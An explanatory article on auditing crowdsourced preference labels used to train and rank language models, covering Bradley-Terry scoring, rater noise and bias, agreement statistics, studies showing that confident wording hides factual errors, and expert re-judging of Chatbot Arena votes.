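# Expert audits of crowdsourced preference labels

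## What it means to audit preference labels

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to judge which answers are good. These judgments are called preference labels. A person either picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer. Companies train models on these labels, and public websites use them to rank models from different companies.

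Many preference labels come from crowd raters, such as paid workers on online platforms, contractors, or website visitors, who weren't selected for their knowledge of the question at hand. An audit compares a set of their labels with reference judgements of the same answers. There is better reason to trust the reference judgements, so the comparison shows how often the crowd erred. If the audit is designed well, it also shows whether the errors follow a pattern, which usually matters more than their number to a developer who trains on the labels.

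### How people make labels and what developers do with them

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Every pair of answers in a ranking counted as one comparison, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. Where several contractors judged the same material, they agreed 72.6% of the time.

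Labels also depend on the instructions given to contractors. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A training label that favours a useful but partly false answer may therefore be correct by the contractor's standard, and an auditor has to know that standard before calling the label wrong.

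Developers then use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this process into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow questions. Second, they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score for how much raters would like it. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels for this last step, so the reward model did all the scoring, and any of the contractors' habits that it had learned affected the scores.

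Public rankings are based on votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle. By January 2024, nine months after it started, the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. It later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, and claimed more than 5 million monthly users when it announced the latest name.

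### From choices to scores

Reward models and the Arena ranking share a piece of mathematics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a score and derives the chance of a win from the gap between two scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.5 in A's favour gives 62%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Arena's statisticians look for the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model on the same principle, with a penalty for each pair of

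−log [ 1 / (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))) ]

where r is the number the reward model gives an answer. The penalty is close to zero when the preferred answer already scores far higher, and it grows as the order reverses. Nothing in it distinguishes a sound label from a mistaken one.

An analyst can also put a feature of the answers into the gap, such as length or confident wording, with a coefficient c:

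gap = (a − b) + c × (feature in A's answer − feature in B's answer)

Suppose the feature is confident wording, present in A's answer and absent from B's, and its coefficient c is 0.3. The odds of A winning rise by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35. Between equally strong models, the confident answer wins 57% of the time instead of 50%. If A would otherwise have won 80% of the time, the same coefficient raises that only to 84%. LMArena similarly describes its style and sentiment control as a way to split preference into components such as tone, formatting and helpfulness.

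A positive coefficient may reflect a bias, but voters who care only about correctness will also produce one if confident answers are correct more often. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out which answers were correct.

### What can serve as a reference

Expert review has the widest scope. A translator can judge whether a translation is faithful, and a doctor can judge whether medical advice is sound. Both can also notice what an answer left out. But each verdict is still one person's opinion. Experts disagree with each other, and a polished style may influence them.

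Fact-checking is narrower than an expert audit. The checker breaks an answer into claims and looks each one up. This shows whether sources support a claim, but not whether the claim was worth making, whether the answer addressed the question, or which of two fully accurate answers a reader should prefer. Some claims have no source to check against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists both expert labels and fact-checking as remedies for what it calls confidence bias, the preference for a fluent wrong answer.

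In an executed test, the auditor runs computer code on inputs whose correct output is known, so the result does not depend on opinion. The tests cover only the behaviour their writer thought of, so a program can pass and still be slow, insecure or unreadable. A badly written test can also reject a good program. Lambert's account of current training suggests that preference labels matter most where no such check exists. Developers now train directly on checkable results in fields like code and mathematics, while preference training deals largely with style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

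Matters of taste have no reference answer. One user wants detail where another finds the same answer too long, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and neither is mistaken. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. They argue that pooling labels recovers a true signal only when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions, but judgements about values often do not.

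Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent raters affect the results in two collections of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The study used ratings rather than pairwise choices, and it tested only consistency, since no stronger judge checked whether the ratings were correct. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass a consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

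An auditor can fairly call a label wrong only if the answers differ on something the auditor can settle using the reference, and if the rater, following their instructions, should have chosen based on that difference.

### Noise, bias and insensitivity

Labels can be wrong because of random noise, systematic bias or insensitivity. Random noise consists of errors in either direction, such as slips of attention, and it shrinks when more raters judge the same item. Systematic bias consists of errors that consistently favor or penalize answers with some feature, and averaging across raters does not remove it. Insensitivity is a failure to tell a good answer from a bad one, without favoring either.

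Suppose two crowds of raters judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and the better answer in each pair is already known from a reference. Each pair has one confidently worded answer and one cautiously worded answer. The confident answer is better in 500 pairs, and the cautious answer is better in the other 500. In the careless crowd, each rater has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly on any pair, independently of the others. In the trusting crowd, every rater chooses correctly on 800 pairs but picks the worse answer on the 200 where it is worded most confidently. A single rater from either crowd gets 20% of the labels wrong on average.

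Now let five raters judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. The careless crowd errs only when at least three of its five raters slip on the same pair, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The error falls from 20% to about 5.8%, and would fall to 2% with nine raters. The trusting crowd's error stays at 20% however many raters vote, because its raters all get the same 200 pairs wrong.

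Here, agreement among raters favors the wrong crowd. Two careless raters give the same verdict on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while two trusting raters always agree, so a manager who judges quality by agreement would keep the trusting crowd. Testing on new raters helps little if they share the same bias. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from some of their contractors and predicted the choices of the rest with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors in the training set. This is good evidence that the contractors shared preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences were sound.

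In real preference data, errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). If raters err 5% of the time on half the pairs and 35% of the time on the other half, the average error rate is 20%, but a majority vote of five raters leaves about 11.8% of labels wrong, twice as many as if the errors were spread evenly.

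Adding raters does not make labels more accurate when the problem is insensitivity. If a program contains a fault that nobody can see by reading it, each rater choosing between that program and a sound one is guessing, and a majority of 501 raters is right half the time, the same as a majority of five. Pure insensitivity is probably rare in practice, because raters who cannot see the fault can still see the layout and the tone, and may decide on those.

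*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates how a bias in preference labels affects a trained model. The paper hypothesises that stress shifts raters' preferences, and its numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for a bias from any cause. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose chance of preferring an answer has shifted by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ, however many labels are collected. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the favoured answer higher by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies that answer's odds by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. At a λ of 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. This assumes that training reaches the ideal optimum, and actual training may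 stop well short of it.

InstructGPT tended to hedge even on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instruction to labelers to reward humility about uncertain knowledge, which the reward model then learned. But a trained model can also have a bias that did not come from the raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as length, structure and jargon had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with human choices. An auditor therefore has to examine the labels directly and cannot infer their faults from the model's.

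### Agreement rate, kappa and miss rate

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, since two people who toss coins between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. It depends on how common each verdict is, so kappas from collections with very different mixes of verdicts are not directly comparable.

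Neither measure reveals a bias. The table sets single raters from the two imaginary crowds against the reference on the same 1,000 pairs.

| | Careless rater | Trusting rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices where the confident answer is better (500 pairs) | 400 | 500 |
| Correct choices where the cautious answer is better (500 pairs) | 400 | 300 |
| Agreement rate with the reference | 80% | 80% |
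| Cohen's kappa | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Votes for the confident answer | 500 | 700 |

The auditor can see the difference only by splitting the pairs by wording. The careless rater makes 100 errors in each direction, while the trusting rater makes all 200 in one direction.

When raters judge single answers as right or wrong, the corresponding figure is the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as right. Some papers call it the false positive rate. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A rater who accepts everything agrees with the reference on 80 answers, with a kappa of 0 and a miss rate of 100%. Another rater, who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 15 of the 80 right ones, also agrees on 80, but with a kappa of 0.47 and a miss rate of 25%. An audit should also report the share of right answers that a rater rejects, because a rater who rejects everything has a miss rate of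 0%.

### What a good audit needs

- Blind adjudicators. The people who give the reference judgement should not know which model wrote an answer or how the crowd voted, since either can sway them.

- A random sample of the labels. If auditors pick out labels that look suspicious, their error rate describes suspicious labels. Size matters as well: with 100 randomly drawn items and an observed error rate of 20%, the margin of uncertainty is about 8 percentage points either way. It widens if the raters resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

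- More than one expert, each working alone. Their agreement with each other gives the crowd's figure a scale. A crowd that agrees with experts 75% of the time is doing badly if the experts agree with each other 95% of the time, and about as well as anyone could if they agree 77% of the time. Chiang and colleagues had two experts re-judge a random selection of battles blind, which meets all the conditions so far.

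- A feature that the auditors vary or at least measure. Without one they can count errors but cannot say which way the errors lean. Measuring a feature in existing answers shows an association, which may have other causes. Varying it gives stronger evidence, provided the rest of the answer stays the same. That is hard to arrange: Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the assertiveness of answers through hidden instructions to the models, and had to re-check the facts themselves because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained.

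## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether overall quality scores reflect factual errors, and whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They released the work in September 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Their raters saw answers in pairs but scored each one separately instead of choosing the better one. The overall scores count as preference labels, while the error checks are correctness judgements of single answers.

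### Which errors lower a quality score

The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or a how-to guide. Four models answered them: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command. Each prompt also had a human-written text, which made 900 texts in all. The crowd raters came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. All were native English speakers with a perfect approval record.

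One group of raters checked every answer for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, claims to be a person or to act as one, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency and self-contradiction. An inconsistent answer misrepresents something in the request, for example by changing a figure from an article it was asked to summarize. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever the request said.

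A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on any criteria they thought important. Using a separate group mattered because the error checkers' own overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did the scores of people who had never seen the list.

The authors then related the two sets of judgements with a Lasso regression:

predicted score = constant − (w₁ × error 1) − (w₂ × error 2) − … − (w₁₀ × error 10)

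Each error term is the crowd's verdict on whether that error is present, and each weight w is the expected loss of score from that error. A Lasso regression fits the weights to predict the scores while penalizing the weights' total size, so an error that explains little gets a weight of exactly zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, and factual error and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four errors were the rarest, appearing in under 1% of answers, so their zero weights don't show that raters tolerate harmful content or bad grammar.

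Factual error may have received a small weight because raters knew an answer was false and liked it anyway, or because they didn't notice the error. The error checkers may also have flagged correct answers by mistake. Suppose 20% of answers contain a factual error, the checkers flag 4.2% of answers, and half of those flags are correct. Then 50% of the flagged answers contain an error, but so do about 19% of the unflagged ones, and a simple comparison of the two groups' scores would show only about a third of the true effect of an error on an answer's score. If every flag were correct, the comparison would show more than 80% of that effect, even though most errors went unflagged.

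There is some evidence that raters flag factual errors where there are none. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the answers. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though moving an answer to a different prompt doesn't change its accuracy and the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence the individual checks. Agreement among raters was also lowest on factual errors, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.94 on refusals.

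### The same prompts in different tones

For the second experiment, the authors put a hidden instruction in front of each prompt. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for long words and technical terms. A baseline with no such instruction made five versions. Answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, replaced the human-written texts. There were 1,500 answers in total, 300 per version.

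A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended, but answers in simple words also sounded less assertive. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The authors left refusals out of their main results and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions.

The authors also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves, and the table uses their verdicts as the reference judgement. The "most caught" columns divide the crowd's rate by the authors' rate. This gives the largest share of errors the crowd can have caught, assuming every flag was correct.

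| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Most caught | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors | Most caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
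| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

The crowd flagged the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found more errors there than in the baseline or cautious answers. The crowd failed to flag at least 79% of the factually wrong baseline answers, 43% of the cautious ones and 91% of the assertive ones. It caught about the same share whether the language was simple or complex, although the authors had expected long words to make a writer seem knowledgeable and therefore correct.

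Inconsistency follows the same pattern as factual error, even though a rater can spot it by comparing the answer with the request, without looking anything up. Repetition is even easier to see, yet the crowd marked it in only 1.2% of assertive answers, while the authors found it in 10.5%. A lack of outside knowledge therefore cannot fully explain what the crowd missed. The crowd also wasn't careless about everything, since its rates for relevance and formatting were much closer to the authors'.

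### How far the numbers hold

The experts wrote the paper themselves and had predicted that confident statements would pass as true. They do not report hiding the instructions from themselves, and anyone can recognise an assertive answer by reading it. If they judged assertive answers more strictly, the gap would look larger than it is. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

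They also checked few answers per version. Spread over five versions, 300 answers come to about 60 each, and fewer once refusals are excluded. The percentages for factual errors are consistent with 12 wrong answers out of 59 for the baseline (95% range roughly 12% to 32%), 6 out of 48 for low assertiveness (roughly 6% to 25%) and 14 out of 57 for high assertiveness (roughly 15% to 37%). These samples are too small to establish that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones.

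The finding about the crowd is more robust. Even if the true error rates were at the ends of their ranges least favourable to it, 25% in cautious answers and 15% in assertive ones, the crowd would have caught at most 29% of the errors in cautious answers and 14% in assertive ones. The rate for cautious answers would still be twice as high, down from six times. This calculation treats the crowd's own rates as exact. They are based on more answers than the authors' rates, since the crowd judged the full set and the authors only a subset. Because the two columns therefore cover different sets of answers, dividing one by the other gives only an estimate.

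How the crowd judged the cautious answers is less clear, because the published rates show how many answers the crowd flagged but not how many of those the authors also found wrong. Raters may have caught more errors in cautious answers because the wording did not reassure them. They may also have flagged correct statements because the writer sounded unsure, as they did with the misplaced answers in the first experiment. If half of the flags on cautious answers were mistaken, the crowd caught at most 28% of the errors there, not 57%. Either behaviour is a systematic bias tied to wording, but the remedies differ. A developer would have to make raters more suspicious of assertive answers in the first case and less suspicious of cautious answers in the second.

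The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which is how the authors explain the lower error rate of these answers. In a published example, the prompt asks how to make sloe gin. Command's answer under the cautious instruction includes a disclaimer of knowing little about sloe gin, then describes how to make ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down is reacting to more than tone. As further support, the authors sorted all the answers by how assertive they sounded to raters, regardless of instruction, and the crowd again flagged fewer errors in the more assertive ones.

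Raters were asked to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccurate facts, but they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the prompt and both answers, check each answer for seven kinds of error, and give two overall scores. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of what the same people could find with more time or more reason to look.

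The authors' method of combining verdicts lowered the crowd's figures further. In the first experiment, each answer had four error checks, and the authors kept the most common verdict, or the average in a tie. The second experiment was set up similarly. Under this rule, a single rater who looked up a claim and found it false was outvoted by three who hadn't. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors, the combined verdict would catch only about 22%. Part of the baseline's 79% miss rate may come from this rule, but the rule does not explain the gap between tones because it was the same for every tone.

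### Assertive answers and overall quality

Answers that sounded more assertive got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. A linear prediction from assertiveness would account for about 46% of the variation in quality scores, but the correlation does not establish that an assertive tone raises the score. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters may instead perceive a good answer as assertive. The rating form makes this more likely because it called the criterion "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was. A rater who has spotted a mistake will probably not find the answer persuasive. A third factor could also affect both ratings, for instance if a model writes more confidently on topics it handles well.

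The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause because the authors chose the tone. Assertive versions scored slightly above the baseline, and cautious versions scored worst. But the cautious versions were also shorter and sometimes avoided the question, so their lower score may be a fair penalty for less useful answers. The small gain for assertive versions is harder to explain by usefulness, because the authors found no fewer factual errors in them.

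At equal quality scores, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other models, and the larger Command model sounded the least assertive. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The two models also differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could explain the result.

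### Hedges in existing preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar tendency in preference labels that developers had used for training. They sorted expressions into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I think it's" or "perhaps". A plain statement has neither. They then counted these expressions in the chosen and rejected answers from four datasets: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", whose name suggests that its preferences may not come from people.

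Raters tended to reject texts with weakeners, which express doubt, but did not favor strengtheners, which express emphatic certainty, over plain wording. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to like strengtheners, but these were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners.

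A reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these collections had a much stronger lean toward confident wording than the raters did. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. If these scores work as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, a strengthener would be preferred to a weakener 94% of the time. The scores may not carry over to whole answers, because sentence fragments are an unusual input for a reward model.

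Plain statements may do well because readers hear them as confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw obscure trivia questions about capitals, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on replies with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about as often, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply had a weakener. The experiment measured reliance rather than preference, but it is consistent with the table above, where the crowd caught errors in ordinary baseline answers at a rate much closer to that for assertive answers than to that for cautious ones.

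When the researchers let people play 50 rounds with feedback, a few confident mistakes by the AI had lasting effects. The AI gave five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds, and people relied on such answers 73% of the time on average. In the later rounds, where its wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision only 86% of the time. People who had instead seen five correct answers in doubtful wording recovered to 98%.

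All the participants were in the United States and all the wording was in English. The 2025 paper *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* extends the question to other languages, including Mandarin. Native-level or near-native speakers rated how certain the answers sounded, and an individual rater matched the group's category between 79% and 93% of the time. The researchers had first selected the raters who best matched their own coding, so untrained readers may agree less.

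### When a hedge is a warning

Preferring unhedged answers is a fault only if raters do it more than the link between hedging and accuracy justifies. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the rejected answers in the preference data were wrong. But they also had nine models answer multiple-choice exam questions and express how certain they were. Of those answers, 53% with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% with weakeners and the 25% expected from guessing. A rater who knew nothing about the subject and always preferred the more certain answer would therefore be right more often than wrong.

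*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar difference when models were not asked to hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If a hedged and an unhedged answer have independent errors and exactly one of them is correct, it is the unhedged one about 73% of the time. Raters who cared only about the truth could easily produce a penalty for hedging as large as the one in the preference data.

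In the same study, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, so a rater who relies on hedges to spot errors will miss most of them. Given one wrong and one correct answer picked at random, a rater who used their level of certainty to guess which was wrong would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction set the tone of the answers, so hedging did not mean the model was unsure. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline, but the crowd raters flagged more. The raters may have treated hedging as a sign of error, a rule that works elsewhere but did not apply to these answers.

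*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested well-placed and misplaced hedges in a task where people work with a model and accept or reject its proposal at each turn. When the experimenters put hedges only on wrong turns, people accepted the correct turns at about the usual rate (74% against 79%, not a significant difference). When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct turns, and people accepted those turns 49% of the time, compared with 87% without the hedge. Thirteen turns is a very small sample, but the drop suggests that people were responding to the wording and could not tell for themselves that the proposal was sound.

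No one seems to have directly repeated the tone experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Its error rates come from 2023 models, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder or easier to see. In the closest recent work, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

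In Anthropic's collection, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14% less often. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, but the support is not fully independent because they used the same collection. The feature also combines honest doubt with evasion, and a rater may dislike only one of them.

The preference for confident wording varied between datasets. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8%, while raters in PRISM, who were discussing subjects such as abortion and religion, marked down answers that asserted definite opinions, also by 8%. In Community Alignment, another collection of conversations about values, saying that the right choice depended on the person had almost no effect on whether raters preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so their results concern how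 much certainty people like on matters of opinion and advice.

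## Chatbot Arena votes re-judged by experts

Unlike the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study, visitors to Chatbot Arena are not paid or given a list of errors to look for. They ask their own questions, sometimes about subjects they know well, and nobody checks how carefully they read the answers. The site's researchers twice had experts re-judge a sample of battles, and both times concluded that the votes were reliable. Surge AI, a company that sells human review of training data, looked at 500 votes and disagreed with more than half of them.

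### Two experts and 320 battles

Chiang and colleagues used battles between GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, and either Llama-2-13B, a small open model from Meta, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They appear to have drawn 160 battles for each pairing. Their wording could also mean 160 in total, or 80 per pairing if split evenly, but the reported percentages fit 160 for each. For example, an agreement rate of 83.1% corresponds to 133 battles out of 160 but to no whole number out of 80.

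The two experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley who did not necessarily know the subject of each battle. They were told to check facts with a search engine or other outside sources, and they spent three to five minutes on a battle on average. GPT-4 also judged the battles, for comparison. The first table shows the agreement rates, and the second shows GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to each judge.

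| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voters and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Expert 1 and GPT-4 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo's wins over Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo's wins over GPT-3.5-Turbo |
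|---|---|---|
| Voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 79.4% |

The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between the two experts to questions without a single right answer, where a judge could defend either response. They put voter-expert agreement 5 to 10 points below expert-expert agreement, and attribute most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They do not report how many of the disputed answers contained a false statement.

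The gap of 5 to 10 points is an average of two very different results. In the Llama battles, voters agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time on average, 14.5 points less than the experts agreed with each other. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the gap was about 1 point, and Expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with Expert 1. With 160 battles, each of these rates is uncertain by roughly 5 to 7 points either way, so the GPT-3.5 gap can't be distinguished from zero.

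### From agreement to accuracy

When a voter and an expert disagree, the expert may be the one who is wrong. The rate at which experts agree with each other makes it possible to estimate how often that happens. Suppose that every battle has a better answer, that each expert finds it with probability a, and that the experts err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

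A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and assuming that experts do better than guessing, gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A voter with accuracy v agrees with an expert at a rate C = av + (1 − a)(1 − v), which rearranges to

v = (C + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

In the Llama battles, A is 0.898 and C is 0.753, which gives about 0.95 for a and 0.78 for v. The experts would therefore have found the better answer about 95% of the time, and the voters about 78%. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the same calculation gives 88% for the experts and 87% for the voters.

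The two experts may differ in accuracy. The three agreement rates are still enough to solve for a separate accuracy for each expert and for the voters. For the GPT-3.5 battles, these are 95% for Expert 2, 87% for the voters and 83% for Expert 1. By this estimate, the voters were more accurate than Expert 1, but the small sample makes the order uncertain.

All these figures depend on the errors being independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. A polished answer with a well-hidden mistake may lead both experts and the voter to choose the worse answer. If this happened in 10% of the Llama battles, the agreement rates in the table could stay the same, but the experts' true accuracy would be about 85% instead of 95%, and the voters' about 68% instead of 78%.

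The assumption that every battle has a better answer is also doubtful. The experts agreed in 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Two flawless experts would agree equally often if 41% of the battles had no better answer and they picked at random in those. The 88% estimate would then be meaningless, because accuracy is undefined in battles with no better answer.

### Lopsided model pairs

Every judge had GPT-4-Turbo winning most of its battles, which raises agreement whether or not the judges read closely. Two judges who voted at random, but favored GPT-4-Turbo as often as the voters (81.2%) and Expert 1 (89.4%) did in the Llama battles, would agree on 74.6% of the battles. The voters and Expert 1 agreed on 72.8%.

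In battles where every verdict named a winner, Cohen's kappa is about −0.07 between the voters and Expert 1, 0.18 between the voters and Expert 2, and 0.51 between the two experts. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the voters' kappas with the two experts are 0.20 and 0.42, and the experts' kappa with each other is only 0.16.

Most votes can be right even when kappa is near zero. If GPT-4-Turbo gave the better answer almost every time, nearly all votes for Llama were mistakes, and different people make mistakes on different battles, so agreement would be no higher than expected by chance. The audit is therefore decent evidence that voters recognize the stronger of two unequal models, but weak evidence that they can identify the battles in which the weaker model gave the better answer. That ability matters more to a developer who trains on individual votes than to someone who only ranks models.

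In the GPT-3.5 battles, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo 122 times and Expert 2 chose it 143 times, and the two disagreed on 27 battles. If there were no ties, Expert 2 must have chosen GPT-4-Turbo in 24 of those and the voters in the other 3. Random voting errors would produce the same pattern, since most of them would be votes against the model that is usually better. The auditors published no breakdown of the disputed battles by length or wording that could separate such errors from bias.

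Both the voters and the experts favored GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the voters did so by a smaller margin. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the models is 1.17 based on the voters' win rate, and 1.55 and 2.13 based on the experts' two win rates.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's agreement with human judges, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. An audit can therefore greatly raise its agreement rate just by comparing unequal models.

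Two later projects applied the design of Chiang and colleagues to other material. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people compare programs and can see the results of running them. Two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 randomly chosen sessions, running all the code and taking ten minutes for each session. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The kappas for agreement with the original votes were 0.61 and 0.72, much higher than those from Chatbot Arena at similar agreement rates. These values imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, so neither side was winning most of the time and the votes must have tracked differences between individual answers.

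In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people chose the better of two animations of a figure made of dots. Two language model researchers re-judged 150 of these comparisons. They agreed with each other on about 95% of them, but with the public on only 84% to 89%. Knowing about language models helps little in judging whether a dotted figure walks convincingly, so the difference more likely reflects how much attention people gave the task.

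### Earlier comparisons between researchers and labelers

Developers checked preference labels against their own judgement before Chatbot Arena existed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ziegler and colleagues, in an early project, agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing gives 25%. They agreed with their paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

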